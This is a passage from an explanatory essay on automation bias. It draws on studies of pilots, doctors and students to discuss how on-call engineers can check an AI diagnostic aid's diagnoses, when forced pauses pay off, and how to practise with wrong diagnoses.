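An on-call engineer could prepare in a similar way if her team's everyday dashboard showed failure rates by server version, because she would then know where to look at 14:10. But this preparation can go out of date. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to reorient themselves.

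Evidence can also steer people before they see a recommendation. The aid marked slightly wet runways in red. Pilots who saw the markings found them hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe, and one said the red had made him look more at Hanover. Pilots with the plain table hardly mentioned the wet runways. A dashboard that colours every recent deployment red could similarly lead an engineer to suspect the wrong cause before the aid shows a diagnosis.

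Showing evidence first adds no delay when the aid is slow, like the tool in *JustDiag!*. While the engineer waits for the diagnosis, the software could display the failure rates on the old and new servers within seconds and ask her what she suspects.

Miller's evaluative AI, described earlier, would not show a diagnosis at all. de Vries, Franke and Schrills, in *Can Less Be More?* (2025), tested this approach with 11 doctors and 10 medical students who assessed broken forearms in children. One system recommended a diagnosis and treatment, and the other gave feedback on the user's own hypotheses. They found no significant differences between doctors and students in how the change of system affected them. When the system was wrong, having no recommendation seemed to hurt the students more than the doctors. This fits the concern that a person with no idea of the cause has nothing to test, but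 with 21 participants it is only a hint.

### Whether people open details on request

An engineer can read a short report with links quickly, but she gets the detail only if she opens the links. No published experiment seems to have measured how often engineers open them during an outage.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors could ask the AI follow-up questions after reading its analysis. Of the 27 doctors who saw the analysis before answering, three asked nothing, compared with 14 of the 43 who answered first. The second group may have had less to ask because the system automatically showed them a comparison of their answers with the AI's, which the first group had to request. The doctors also spent over ten minutes on each case, more than the engineer can spare.

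The life-support simulation described earlier is a closer match, because students had to click to see each reading while a fault waited for repair. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), students opened on average only 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, although the experimenters had warned them to check. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis had opened 49%, compared with 89% for those who caught it. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), the average was above 90%. The habit of opening readings varies, even among students with similar training.

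This is another reason to put the comparison of old and new servers in the message itself, and to use links only for details the engineer usually doesn't need for the decision.

### Interrupting only when it is worth it

An engineer may reasonably object that a forced pause takes time she doesn't have, and that she will find a way around it. If the software demands a hypothesis before every restart, she will soon just type "x" in the box. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing designs made automation bias worse. It also mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings.

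Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective interruptions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes a similar idea, an AI adviser that offers or withholds a recommendation case by case, based on its own confidence, the person's confidence and how likely the person is to accept the advice.

A team can estimate which cases those are. Suppose a pause takes 30 seconds and affects engineers as the forcing designs affected Buçinca and colleagues' participants. They act on 16 percentage points fewer of the wrong diagnoses, but reject five points more of the right ones, and each of those rejections costs 15 minutes of searching. With p and C as in the earlier checking rule, the average gain from the pause is

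0.16pC − 0.05 × 15 × (1 − p) − 0.5 minutes.

| Cost of acting on a wrong diagnosis | Aid wrong 5% of the time | Aid wrong 20% of the time | Aid wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | −1.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| 25 minutes | −1.0 | −0.3 | +1.1 |
| 2 hours | −0.3 | +2.7 | +8.7 |

The pause loses time in most of the cases in the table. It saves time when a mistake would waste hours, unless the aid is nearly always right. It also saves time when a mistake would waste a moderate amount of time and the aid is very unreliable. People choosing ingredients may react differently from engineers, so a team should replace these figures with its own.

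It is safer to trigger the pause when a mistake would be serious than when the aid's confidence is low, because a pause based on low confidence will not appear when the aid is confidently wrong. The team can list actions that are hard to undo in advance, such as switching to the backup database, without relying on the aid's judgment.

Limiting the pause to those actions answers most of the objection. The engineer would see it a few times a year, when the check is worth a minute's delay, and would have less reason to develop a habit of clicking through it. To make the pause useful, the software could display the latest comparison before the switch and ask her to name the reading that shows the main database has failed. She still needs a way to skip the question if the deadline leaves no time for it, and the software should record when she does.

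### Practising with wrong diagnoses

Before an outage begins, a team can also change what engineers expect from the AI's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which 24 students trained on the life-support simulation. Some received wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could fail. In the test that followed, those who had received wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault.

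Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of failure, again with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded. During training, the aid failed to announce two of ten faults for half of the students. The rest heard a warning about failures but saw none. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last fault.

| Error in the test | Students who had practised with missed alarms | Students who had only heard a warning |
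|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |

Practice made the students watch the gauges more closely between alarms, but it did not improve how they checked diagnoses. Of all the students, 74% followed the wrong diagnosis, and these students were split almost equally between the two groups.

The kind of failure matters because people seem to judge each function of an aid separately. A student who has learned that alarms can fail to sound has a reason to check the gauges when no alarm sounds, but that lesson gives her no reason to doubt the diagnosis when one does. Likewise, an on-call engineer who has practised only with outages the aid missed may still accept "Root cause: the 14:02 deployment" without checking. Practice with wrong deployment diagnoses might not carry over to hardware diagnoses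 either, though neither experiment tested this.

Seeing the aid fail can also reduce the number of wrong diagnoses users accept, which more checking alone does not guarantee. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment with 88 students, described earlier, one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session was enough to have this effect. The early failure also led students to open more of the necessary readings (97% instead of 92%), and they did not take significantly longer over their checks.

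Students' trust fell sharply after the first wrong diagnosis and recovered only slowly, whereas seeing 20 correct diagnoses rather than five made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong one. But the session took about two hours at most, so the experiment can't show whether the effect of a wrong diagnosis would last through three months on call. It also didn't measure how many correct diagnoses students rejected, and teaching people to doubt an aid risks making them reject more of these.

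### What pilots refused to do in an emergency

Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, interviewed three experienced pilots about two designs for an aid for choosing an airport in an emergency. One design highlighted facts the pilot should know, and the other ranked airports.

All three pilots said they had to be able to rely on such a system before they would use it. They rejected the idea of deciding during an emergency how far to trust it. When the interviewers asked one pilot whether he would worry about missing information or miscalculations, he said that using the system with that attitude would occupy him "more than taking the decision myself". His objection applies to much of the research on calibrated trust, where researchers expect people to judge the aid afresh in each case.

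Two of the pilots also insisted that they check everything and never trust anything blindly. The two positions are compatible if checking means looking at facts. None of the three cared how the AI worked internally, but all wanted to know where its information came from, and one asked for links to the raw data in documents pilots already use. Comparing old and new servers is a check of facts in this sense, whereas interpreting a confidence score of 73% while payments fail is closer to what the pilots refused to do.

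In one of three interviews, a pilot who had experienced four or five diversions in twelve years doubted that pilots would accept a system they used only for diversions. An engineer who opens the diagnostic aid only during major outages will be just as unfamiliar with it, so the team should prepare by also using it for minor faults. The researchers describe the interviews as work in progress, and three interviews can't establish what pilots in general want, let alone engineers. The pilots also demanded guaranteed reliability, which no current diagnostic aid can provide.

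### What to settle before the outage

Much of the judgment about trust can take place before the alarm. From its replays of past incidents, a team knows where its aid is weak, and it can turn that knowledge into a few lines for whoever is on call:

> Engineers should not act on a hardware diagnosis without a second source. If logs are missing, they should treat any diagnosis as a guess. For a deployment, they should compare old and new servers first. The on-call engineer may reject any diagnosis. Switching to the backup database needs a second engineer, unless nobody answers within three minutes.

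With these invented instructions, the engineer at 14:12 only has to recognise which case she is in, instead of estimating how reliable the aid is.

Practice incidents should cover the same weak spots. One might contain a wrong deployment diagnosis, another a wrong hardware diagnosis and a third a fault that the aid never reports. Some diagnoses should be right, so that engineers also practise accepting them. After each incident, the engineer should learn the true cause and see which reading would have revealed it. Otherwise, someone who followed a wrong diagnosis might never find out that it was wrong. Monitoring how engineers use the aid in real incidents can then show whether they check its diagnoses less between drills.

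The rule about who may override the aid needs the most care, because engineers may fear blame for rejecting a diagnosis that turns out to be right. A pilot in Storath and colleagues' study said that if something went wrong, he could show a judge a screenshot of the certified system and say "that's what I've followed". Engineers facing an incident review have a similar incentive to follow the aid. The team can reduce this incentive by stating in advance that engineers may reject a diagnosis if they record their reason, and that reviewers will ask what they checked whether or not they followed the aid.

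The order in which colleagues speak matters too. One captain in Zhang and colleagues' study said he doesn't reveal his choice of airport until the first officer has proposed one, because a first officer who hears it first will agree with it. If two engineers have to approve the switch to the backup database, the second should look at the readings before she hears what the aid and her colleague have concluded.
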